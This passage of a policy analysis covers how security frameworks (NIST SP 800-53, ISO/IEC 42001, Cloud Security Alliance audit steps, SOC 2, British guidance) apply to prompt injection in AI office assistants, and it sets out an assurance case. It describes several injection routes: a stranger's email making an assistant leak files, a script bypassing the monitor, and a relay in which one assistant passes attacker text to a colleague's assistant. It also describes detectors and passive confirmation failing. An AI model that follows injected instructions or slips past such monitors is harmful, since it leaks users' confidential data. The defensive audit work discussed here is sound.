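The NIST baselines deliberately leave out some threats and conditions, including insiders, sophisticated attackers who persist for a long time, and systems that exchange data across security domains. Where one of these applies, NIST expects that the agency will probably need more controls.

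An assessor could use this passage to argue for a reference monitor, because an assistant that reads strangers' mail and confidential files in the same session combines data that the organisation would normally protect under different rules. If the agency accepts the argument, it has a reason to add the monitor, the labels and the trusted path. If it does not, the assessor can record a weakness but cannot fail the assistant for lacking a control that nobody selected.

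When a control is technically infeasible or too expensive, an agency may replace it with a compensating control that gives comparable protection, as long as it explains the choice and accepts the risk. A supplier might use this provision to propose an injection detector in place of rules on information flow. The agency would then have to explain why the detector gives comparable protection, which is hard because adaptive attackers have often defeated such defences.

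Agencies can also inherit controls from a provider. If the assistant runs in a cloud whose operator already enforces rules on information flow, the agency need not build its own. NIST leaves the agency to decide whether the inherited control protects the system well enough. For an assistant, the control often would not be enough, because the cloud operator can block a forbidden network address but does not know whether an email's recipient came from a stranger's text.

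The selection of controls affects which faults from the invented audit an assessor should find. The credential that allowed the assistant to delete mail breaches least privilege, so an assessor should find it in a moderate system. The rule that let invitations go to outside guests without confirmation breaches information flow enforcement, if the agency's policy covers invitations. The maintenance script that bypassed the monitor to send mail breaches the requirement that the monitor always be invoked, and the calendar tool's wrong labels fall under the control on security attributes. An agency that used the high baseline unchanged would have neither of the last two controls on its list.

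An assessor could also pass each control separately and miss a weakness in how they work together. NIST describes the traditional method as producing a series of pass or fail results, and suggests grouping the controls that serve one purpose and judging whether they achieve it together. For the assistant, the purpose might be to ensure that no stranger's text can cause data to be sent out. The maintenance script is then relevant, even though it belongs to another team.

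### An overlay for AI systems, still to come

NIST could close some of these gaps with an overlay, which is a baseline already adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, additions and guidance. An overlay for agents could include the reference monitor, so that each agency would no longer have to justify it separately.

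According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project plans overlays for five uses:

- assistants and other systems built on generative AI
- predictive AI
- single agents
- groups of agents
- the work of AI developers

The office assistant fits the first description and, because it acts through tools, the third as well.

NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, with comments due by 13 February. In December 2026, that outline was still the only one on the project's page. Injection matters least for predictive AI, because a model that estimates credit risk from a table of figures, for example, usually receives no text that could contain an instruction.

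On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its COSAiS project COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned agent overlays are now for "SI Agents". NIST has not altered its older documents, so a search for the American rules on agents has to cover both names.

Until the overlays appear, an agency has to work out for itself how the general SP 800-53 catalogue applies to an AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum considers the catalogue still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, which includes the monitor, but reports that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark or adversarial testing method. An agency that wants test evidence therefore has to specify the attackers, the attempts and the pass mark itself.

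### NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to governing AI that is separate from the control catalogue and much more general. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements.

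Zhou and colleagues compare seven groups of frameworks and conclude that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 address the security of a model's behaviour only at the level of the management system. The evidence therefore concerns the supplier's processes. Even with no monitor, the office assistant's supplier could answer yes if an auditor asked whether it had identified prompt injection as a risk, made someone responsible for it and reviewed the measures against it.

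A company whose product had a flaw like EchoLeak could still earn such a certificate. It could have assessed the risk of injection, chosen the same defences as Microsoft, documented them and met the standard, even though a single email could extract confidential files. After the discovery, the auditor could examine how the company handled the report, and might find that taking five months breached the company's own deadline. But a customer would not learn from that finding whether the repaired product had another way to leak data.

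A certificate is still some evidence that a supplier keeps records of its risks and decisions. With those records, the supplier can give a later auditor a list of tools and the reasons for each permission. A supplier without them may not know which tools it has connected.

The master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026) argues that neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains the specific, testable controls needed to audit a deployed system. Bhaladhare wrote 30 such controls and built an LLM-based tool that reads a company's documents and scores each control from 0 to 5. She also found that the NIST framework has no dedicated entry for three of the ten risks on OWASP's list for LLM applications. The framework does have entries for prompt injection, but they are too general to test.

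Her evaluation gives an idea of how reliable such document reviews are. She invented three companies at different levels of maturity, wrote evidence for each, and had two people independently check all 90 assessments. The two agreed on only 65 (72.2%), even though the invented evidence is probably tidier than real files. The tool agreed with the human consensus on 81.1%.

The three companies received overall scores of 23%, 33% and 71%. A buyer cannot infer resistance to injection from the 71% score, because a company can score well overall and still do poorly on the one control that matters for a particular product. A companion thesis by Harsh Jannawar covers automated attacks on the systems themselves.

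Lists of attacks such as OWASP's are more specific about the threat. Zhou and colleagues match prompt injection to OWASP's first category and note that another category, "excessive agency", also concerns a model's behaviour. MITRE ATLAS gives prompt injection its own number. These lists help an auditor decide what to look for, but as Bhaladhare points out, a list of what can go wrong does not include a method for assessing whether a company has dealt with it.

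China regulates generative AI services directly. Zhou and colleagues report that its interim measures focus on the content that services produce, personal information and the labelling of generated material, and that a national standard adds security requirements for training data and models. None of these topics covers an agent's permission to send a file.

In the same comparison, none of the seven groups of frameworks, which include the EU's AI Act, requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. This affects every audit of a rented model, because a supplier can comply with all of these frameworks without giving the customer a way to detect that the host has replaced the model.

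### The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps

The most detailed audit instructions are in the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The guidelines list the steps for auditing each control in the association's AI Controls Matrix. They are voluntary and apply to companies that build products on top of models, such as the supplier of the office assistant.

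The control closest to prompt injection, AIS-15, requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". The auditor interviews the engineers, checks how the product assembles the model's input, and looks for delimiters, structured formats or separate message types. They then try to break the separation, for example by typing the delimiters into a form or placing instructions in a field meant for data.

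Some of these checks are worthwhile. For example, a user who types the marker that opens the system prompt can forge a message from the supplier if the harness passes the marker on unchanged. Ordinary code can reliably remove such markers, and an auditor can confirm that it does.

As a whole, however, AIS-15 requires something that no current model provides, so an auditor who applied it literally would have to fail every product that reads outside text. In practice, auditors are more likely to confirm that the delimiters exist, try some attacks and pass the product. The customer would then receive a favourable finding about a separation that the model does not maintain.

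AIS-15 is also mainly about users who type hostile text. When an assistant fetches a stranger's email, the text reaches the model as data, and the control's closest match for this case is its step about instructions in data fields.

The control on agents, AIS-11, is a better basis for auditing the office assistant. The auditor obtains a list of each agent's permitted actions and the interfaces it can call, then verifies that a technical control, such as a container or a filter between the agent and its tools, enforces those limits. The auditor also checks the logs for unapproved tool calls and whether users must confirm actions in sensitive areas. Most of this is architectural evidence, and an assistant whose only limits are in its system prompt should fail.

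A filter that checks only which tools an agent may call could still satisfy the control, because it would enforce the list of permitted actions and the control does not require it to check where an argument came from. Most attacks in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests got past a monitor of that kind. An audit should also check more than whether user confirmation exists, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests passively may create only an illusion of oversight.

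Another control, AIS-13, covers sandboxes, the isolated environments in which tools run. The auditor first obtains a full inventory of tools and plugins, then compares it with the documentation, permission settings and data-flow diagrams. This comparison can reveal unlisted routes, where the most serious faults often lie. The auditor also checks limits on network access and reviews the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox.

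But after compiling the inventory, the auditor examines only a sample of the tools, chosen by risk. A sample is poor support for a claim that no route exists. An auditor who picked four of the assistant's eight tools at random would have a 50% chance of missing the single faulty one. Choosing by risk improves the odds only if somebody has recognised the risk, and the developer in the invented audit had not done so for invitations. With only eight tools, the auditor should check them all.

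The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that security tests cover prompt injection (AIS-05) and that specialists periodically attack the product with difficult inputs, including several languages and media (AIS-09). These steps set no number of attempts and no maximum success rate for the attacks. Auditors check that the supplier tracks the results and fixes the problems. A supplier whose assistant fails half of its tests could therefore satisfy the steps with a good record of its failures and a plan to reduce them, unless the auditor judged this insufficient.

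The guidelines require an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, so they handle change better than an annual certificate does. If an assistant gained a calendar tool in March and the supplier recognised the tool as a significant change, the next assessment would not have to wait until December.

### SOC 2 reports

Business customers in the United States often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the controls the supplier has described. The accountant judges these controls against general criteria for matters such as security and confidentiality. One type of report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and another also covers how well they worked over several months.

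The supplier's description of its system largely determines what a SOC 2 report can show about prompt injection. If the description covers staff accounts, backups and encryption, the accountant may never look at the assistant's tools. If it includes a control that routes every outgoing message through the monitor, the accountant has to test that control, and the report contains some architectural evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore instructs auditors who receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate to check whether its scope included AI-specific risks.

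Before signing a contract, a bank can ask the supplier to add the monitor, the list of routes and the daily message limit to the controls in its next SOC 2 report, instead of just asking whether it has one. The accountant would then sample records of the monitor's decisions over several months. This sampling would not replace the 32 test requests, because a sample of normal traffic may contain no forbidden requests.

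### British guidance

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI developed its baseline standard from it. The code has much the same strengths and gaps as that standard. It calls for limited permissions and security tests, but it does not call for every action to go through a check that the model cannot alter.

The National Cyber Security Centre's advice, in David C's article, goes further on injection itself, because it directs designers to limit the damage an injection can do as well as its likelihood. An auditor who accepts this advice has to ask what happens after the model follows a hostile instruction, and can answer only with evidence about the surrounding system. The article is guidance, so an auditor can cite it in an argument, but it doesn't oblige suppliers to do anything. It can still matter in a contract,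 or where a supplier has to justify using a detector instead of a stronger control.

### The frameworks compared

In the table, "architectural" means that an assessor can ask for architectural evidence under the framework, not that the evidence has to show that injection cannot cause a particular action.

| Framework | Binding or voluntary | Closest to prompt injection | Kind of evidence | Who checks |
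|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, moderate baseline | Binding on US federal agencies | Least privilege and information flow enforcement | Architectural, test and process | Independent assessors |
| SP 800-53, high baseline | Binding on US federal agencies | The same, with the developer's architecture and isolated security functions | Architectural, test and process | Independent assessors |
| NIST's AI overlays (COSIS) | No overlay for assistants or agents yet | Not yet known | Not yet known | Nobody yet |
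| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | General information security risks | Process | The organisation itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | The organisation's own assessment and treatment of risks | Process | A certification body |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Voluntary | Separation of instructions from data (AIS-15) | Test and process | Internal or outside auditors, with an independent assessment every year |
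| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Voluntary | Boundaries for agents (AIS-11) | Architectural and process | The same auditors |
| SOC 2 | Voluntary, though customers may insist on it | Whatever controls the supplier describes | Process, and architectural if the description includes the monitor | An independent accountant |
| British code of practice | Voluntary | Limited permissions and tests before release | Test and process, with some architectural | The organisation itself |
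| National Cyber Security Centre's advice | Voluntary | Reducing the impact of a confused model | None specified | Nobody |

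## Whether regulators should require architectural evidence

A supplier can satisfy most of these frameworks without ever showing that a stranger's email cannot make its assistant send a file. The case for requiring such evidence rests on five premises:

1. Attack tests cannot put a limit on what an adaptive attacker will achieve.
2. A system's design can put a limit on a stated class of harm.
3. Auditors can check whether a design does so.
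4. Existing law can carry the demand for this evidence.
5. The gain is greater than the cost.

All five have to hold. If tests could limit an adaptive attacker, for example, a regulator could simply ask for test results.

In March 2026, companies, researchers and lobby groups responded to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, counts more than 80 substantive comments. The most common recommendation was to add guidance on agents to existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. The official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns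 hold back their adoption.

The commenters disagree more about what regulators should require than about the engineering. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, opposes prescriptive rules but writes that securing agents takes deterministic measures as well as defences that depend on the model's reasoning.

### Premise 1: tests cannot limit an adaptive attacker

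Companies that sell agents largely concede this premise. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". Anthropic, which reports lower attack success rates than its competitors, told NIST that no model will ever withstand every hostile input. It added that a system that depends on perfect behaviour from its model will eventually fail.

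One can accept all this and still object that models are improving quickly, and that nobody demands proof from other security products. Banks, for example, buy firewalls that attackers sometimes get through. If attack success rates keep falling, a good test result may soon be enough.

The improvement is real, but the tests would have to get larger as reliability increases. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Princeton researchers put the reliability needed in critical infrastructure at 99.9% to 99.999%. If a regulator applied those figures to prompt injection, a supplier would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a successful attack to support the lower figure and about 300,000 to support the higher one. The result would still cover only attacks like those in the test.

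Even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms when attacks are rare, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the comment from the AI company Perplexity. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile emails but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million emails, it catches 99 hostile ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of its alarms are false, so the supplier will be tempted to make it less sensitive.

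The small number of known attacks is not very reassuring either. Anthropic thinks most criminals still earn more from phishing and ransomware than they would from attacking agents, but expects this to change as agents gain access to more valuable data.

The comparison with firewalls limits what a regulator can reasonably ask for. Premise 1 supports asking for a description of the design that an evaluator can check and attack, like what smart card makers supply, but not for a mathematical proof.

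### Premise 2: design can limit a stated class of harm

Anthropic points out that the same successful injection has different consequences for an agent in a closed environment with few permissions than for one with broad access to files and stored passwords. Li and colleagues at Perplexity conclude that an agent needs at least one layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model generates. Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, quoted by Help Net Security, likewise write that "the model is never the control". The design pattern they consider most important is refusal by default, in which the system rejects any tool call that no rule permits.

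However, these limits leave out much that matters. They do not stop false summaries, and Li and colleagues add the case of an agent that buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. Anthropic describes three failures that need no attacker at all:

- A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", and it deletes more than the user intended.
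- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information.

Design can address more of these problems than one might expect. The office assistant cannot delete anything, so a misunderstood request would leave the mail intact. An auditor who lists every route out of the system would find the calendar, as the bank's auditor did, and the supplier could apply the same rules to invitations as to mail. The salaries are harder to protect, because access rules do not stop the assistant from combining documents that the employee may read.

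Some suppliers try to extend the limits to the text itself. SC Media's *Why regulated industries need architectural defenses against prompt injection*, an opinion column, describes a LexisNexis system that analyses companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The system can search only a fixed collection of over 16 million filings and blocks any statement it cannot trace to a particular paragraph. Ordinary code can check that the paragraph exists, but judging whether it supports the statement is much harder. The column quotes the system's designer and gives no test results.

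So premise 2 holds only for harms the supplier has named. The supplier should also list the harms the design does not limit. For example, a customer who reads that no data can leave without confirmation should learn in the same document that a summary may be false.

### Premise 3: auditors can check the design

Auditing the office assistant mostly required ordinary security skills, such as reading permissions, tracing routes and sending test requests to the monitor. Writing new attacks on a model is probably a rarer skill. Anthropic told NIST that testing an agent under realistic conditions takes custom engineering every time, so such testing is rare and the results are hard to compare.

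Auditors would probably be scarce if a law suddenly required thousands of such audits. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues for binding requirements but also predicts a shortage. It proposes a national testing service, with the Department of Energy's laboratories as partners, for agencies that lack their own specialists. It also recommends that NIST add procedures for agents to its assessment guide, so that each assessor does not have to invent them.

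The greater danger is that suppliers will meet the requirement with paperwork alone. The SC Media column suggests questions for suppliers, such as whether the architecture defines the boundaries of what the system can retrieve, but a supplier can answer yes without proving it. Li and colleagues ask NIST for a reference architecture that auditors could use as a checklist, which would be useful but invites the same kind of answer. A regulator can reduce this danger by requiring a demonstration in which the supplier replaces the model with a program that requests every forbidden action while the assessor watches. This will probably expose a monitor that does not work, which a diagram of the monitor would not.

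CCIA warns that mandatory public disclosures could give attackers a roadmap. A supplier can avoid this by giving the detailed evidence to the assessor in confidence and publishing only the claim and its limits.

### Premise 4: existing law can carry the demand

CCIA wants the government to define the required safety outcomes and let industry decide how to build agents, citing aviation's move towards performance-based rules. European lawmakers had a similar aim. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act deliberately regulates AI systems rather than architectural patterns, so that its definitions don't need updating whenever the technology changes. On this view, requiring architectural evidence would bring back the technical detail that lawmakers chose to leave out.

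But a regulator can ask for evidence that a result will hold without telling the supplier what to build. "No outsider's email can make the assistant send a file" specifies an outcome. Failed attacks cannot establish it, so the supplier has to point to whichever design it chose. The aviation example is also weaker than it looks, because the announcement that CCIA cites concerns recreational and light-sport aircraft. A test pilot can measure how such an aircraft performs, and flying conditions don't adapt to the test results as attackers can.

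This evidence fits within existing rules. Both European laws require an architecture description, and NIST's catalogue includes a reference monitor control, though no baseline requires it. Regulators could issue guidance on what the architecture description must show. FDD goes further, proposing that NIST's standards include minimum engineering requirements for agents and that compliance be a condition of federal purchases. It also wants interim guidance for agencies that cannot wait for NIST's overlays on agents.

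Most trade associations want any guidance to remain voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that it would stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a NIST standard when judging whether a company was negligent, and federal buyers and insurers to adopt it too. If they are right, what a standard requires matters more than whether it is formally voluntary.

Existing law has a gap that guidance cannot close. The AI Act does not require anyone to examine an ordinary office assistant before sale, and the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover one that runs purely as an online service. Either lawmakers would have to change the law to require architectural evidence for such a service, or customers would have to demand it in their contracts.

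### Premise 5: the gain is greater than the cost

This premise has the least supporting evidence. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that the comments to NIST focus on threats and controls and contain little about the economic effects of standards.

Whether regulators should require architectural evidence depends on how much harm an injection could do and how many customers the supplier has. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence for one product costs €200,000 and a leak of confidential files costs a customer €100,000 on average. The requirement saves money if it prevents more than two leaks. If the worst an injection can do is misfile a newsletter, at a cost of €1, the requirement would have to prevent more than 200,000 mistakes. A supplier with 1,000 customers would have to recover €200 from each, while a supplier with ten would have to recover €20,000 from each.

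According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, only the app developers' association ACT directly addressed the burden on small firms, warning that guidance written for the largest cloud companies could lock small developers out. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that a standard based on one architecture favours companies whose products already match it, and that a mandatory enforcement layer could have the same effect. They do not think any single company could dominate the rules now, because the industry is too fragmented. A small supplier could buy an evaluated monitor instead of building one, but if only a few companies sold approved monitors, those companies would gain a lasting advantage.

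Restrictions can also make an assistant less useful, as the results for FIDES showed. Anthropic says that if a person has to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. But it points out that a tighter boundary lets an agent work more freely inside it. The office assistant does not have to ask before every search if it cannot send the results to a stranger. Evidence about design might increase sales, since Anthropic says large enterprises and regulated industries need security guarantees before they will use agents for sensitive work.

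The remaining worry is that rules would lock companies into today's designs. Anthropic writes that the technology is "evolving too quickly for mandated designs". Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products under supervision, for what it calls the "pace problem". Anthropic has a commercial interest in freedom to change its products, but its objection is sound, because a rule written in 2024 might have required delimiters and detectors, which adaptive attackers broke a year later.

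However, this objection applies to prescribing a design, not to asking for evidence about one. Anthropic itself advises companies that deploy agents to ask how much damage a compromised model could do, and companies cannot answer that question without knowing how the system is built.

Premise 5 is therefore plausible for an assistant that handles contracts but false for one that sorts newsletters, so a sensible rule has to treat them differently.

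### Three possible rules

A regulator could write one of these rules:

- Maximum success rate: attacks may succeed in at most 1% of test scenarios, with ten attempts in each.
- Mandated design: every product with an LLM must separate planning from reading untrusted text, as CaMeL does, and check every tool call.
- Claim-based rule: a provider whose system combines untrusted content with consequential actions must submit an assurance case or justify another approach.

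A consequential action is one that discloses data, spends money or changes something the user cannot easily restore. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions.

The table applies the rules to the office assistant and to a chatbot that has no tools and only answers questions.

| Rule | Office assistant | Chatbot without tools | How a supplier could comply without making the product safer |
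|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum success rate | Covers false summaries as well as leaks, but tolerates leaks in 1% of scenarios | Requires expensive tests, although a successful attack usually produces only bad text | Test with weak attackers or easy scenarios |
| Mandated design | Stops many attacks, but blocks tasks whose steps depend on the content of a mail | Requires a monitor that has nothing to check | Install the monitor with a policy that permits almost everything |
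| Claim-based rule | Requires evidence that injected text cannot cause a leak, but covers false summaries only if the regulator adds them | Does not apply, once the provider has shown that data has no way out | Make a narrow claim, or give a weak reason for another approach |

A rule setting a maximum attack success rate would be meaningful only if the regulator specified the attackers and the tasks, and required new tests whenever the model changed. Anthropic would probably find this rule the easiest to accept, since the company suggests including measurement in regulation where appropriate. The rule works best for harm that comes through text, where a measured rate is the only evidence available.

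A mandated design could also be much simpler than CaMeL. In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says a ban similar to Meta's Rule of Two may suit higher-risk uses. The office assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders or by writing only to approved recipients. An assessor could check either restriction quickly. But unlike Meta's rule, the ban would rule out an assistant that asks the employee to confirm each outside message, even if confirmation worked well.

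Applying the claim-based rule requires knowing which systems it covers. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under EU law is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. That inventory would also show whether the rule applies. Even the chatbot's provider would need a short inventory, because a chat window that loads images from outside addresses can leak data.

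To prevent narrow claims, the regulator should list the outcomes that every assurance case must address. FDD recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory called Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering. Engineers start with the outcomes that must never happen, trace the paths that lead to them, and change the design to remove those paths. FDD acknowledges that the method suits clearly defined scenarios and also needs monitoring and human oversight. For the office assistant, the list would include disclosure and deletion. The provider of an assistant that sorts newsletters could justify another approach by showing that the user can undo everything the assistant does.

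Of the three, the claim-based rule fits the five premises best, because it requires architectural evidence only where an injection can do serious harm and leaves the choice of design open. Assistants that write summaries would also need an attack test. The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the assessor's judgement, so two assessors might reach different decisions about the same assistant.

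### An assurance case for the office assistant

The following case uses the invented findings from the bank's audit. Its claim is that in release 4.3, as the bank runs it, text from outside the company cannot cause the assistant to send company data outside the company unless the employee has confirmed the exact recipient and the exact text to be sent.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption | How a sceptical assessor would attack it |
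|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data can leave only through the nine tools and the answer on the screen | The design review; 30 days of mail server records, with the one bypass corrected | No other program uses the assistant's account | Look for a script that runs once a quarter, which 30 days of records could miss |
| 2. Every tool call passes through the monitor, and code removes images from answers | The permission check and the code analysis | The analysis missed no call | Call each tool directly with the assistant's credentials |
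| 3. If untrusted content prompted a call that would send data outside, the monitor refuses it or asks the employee | The solver's analysis of the policy; 36 requests from a program in the model's place | The solver is correct, and the monitor has loaded every rule | Restart the monitor with one file of rules missing |
| 4. The labels for origin and recipient are correct | Sentences planted in mail, files, pasted text and notes; tests with disguised addresses and outside guests | Text keeps its label wherever it goes | Find a place where text loses its label |
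| 5. The assistant sends exactly what the employee confirmed | A test that changes the text after confirmation | The employee reads the text before confirming it | Watch how employees confirm messages on a busy day |
| 6. The bank runs the audited release | The attested hash, which matches the one in the audit report | The enclave is secure, and the hash covers every relevant setting | Change a setting and see whether the hash changes |

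The claim follows if all six steps hold, but it loses its support if any one fails. If an assessor is 95% sure of each step and their doubts about the steps are independent, they can be only about 74% sure that all six hold. It therefore makes sense to challenge the weakest steps first.

The bank's auditor has already found one program that used the assistant's account without anyone's knowledge, so there is reason to doubt step 1. The assessor could ask the supplier to give the monitor a new credential and cancel the old one. Any other program using the old credential would then stop working, and its owners would soon complain.

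Step 5 has a different weakness, because its claim remains formally true even if employees confirm every message without reading it. Anthropic found that experienced users of its programming agent approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often. The assessor should ask how long employees take to confirm a message and how often they refuse. Planting test messages that an attentive employee would reject can show whether employees read what they confirm.

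The most damaging attack is on step 4, and it uses two assistants. A stranger's email makes Ann's assistant send her colleague Ben a message asking for the latest contract to go to an outside address. Ann's monitor allows the message because Ben works for the company. Ben later tells his assistant to deal with requests from colleagues. Ordinary email does not carry the monitor's labels, so Ben's assistant may treat the message as trusted and send the contract without asking him. Both monitors would have followed their rules. Anthropic warns of this problem in systems with several agents, where an attacker's text gains authority when one agent passes it to another.

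The planted sentences did not reveal this gap because the auditor followed them through only one assistant. The supplier could close it by treating every message written by an assistant as untrusted, though Ben would then have to confirm more of his outgoing mail. To test this fix, the auditor would have to plant a sentence in Ann's mailbox and check its label when it reaches Ben's monitor.
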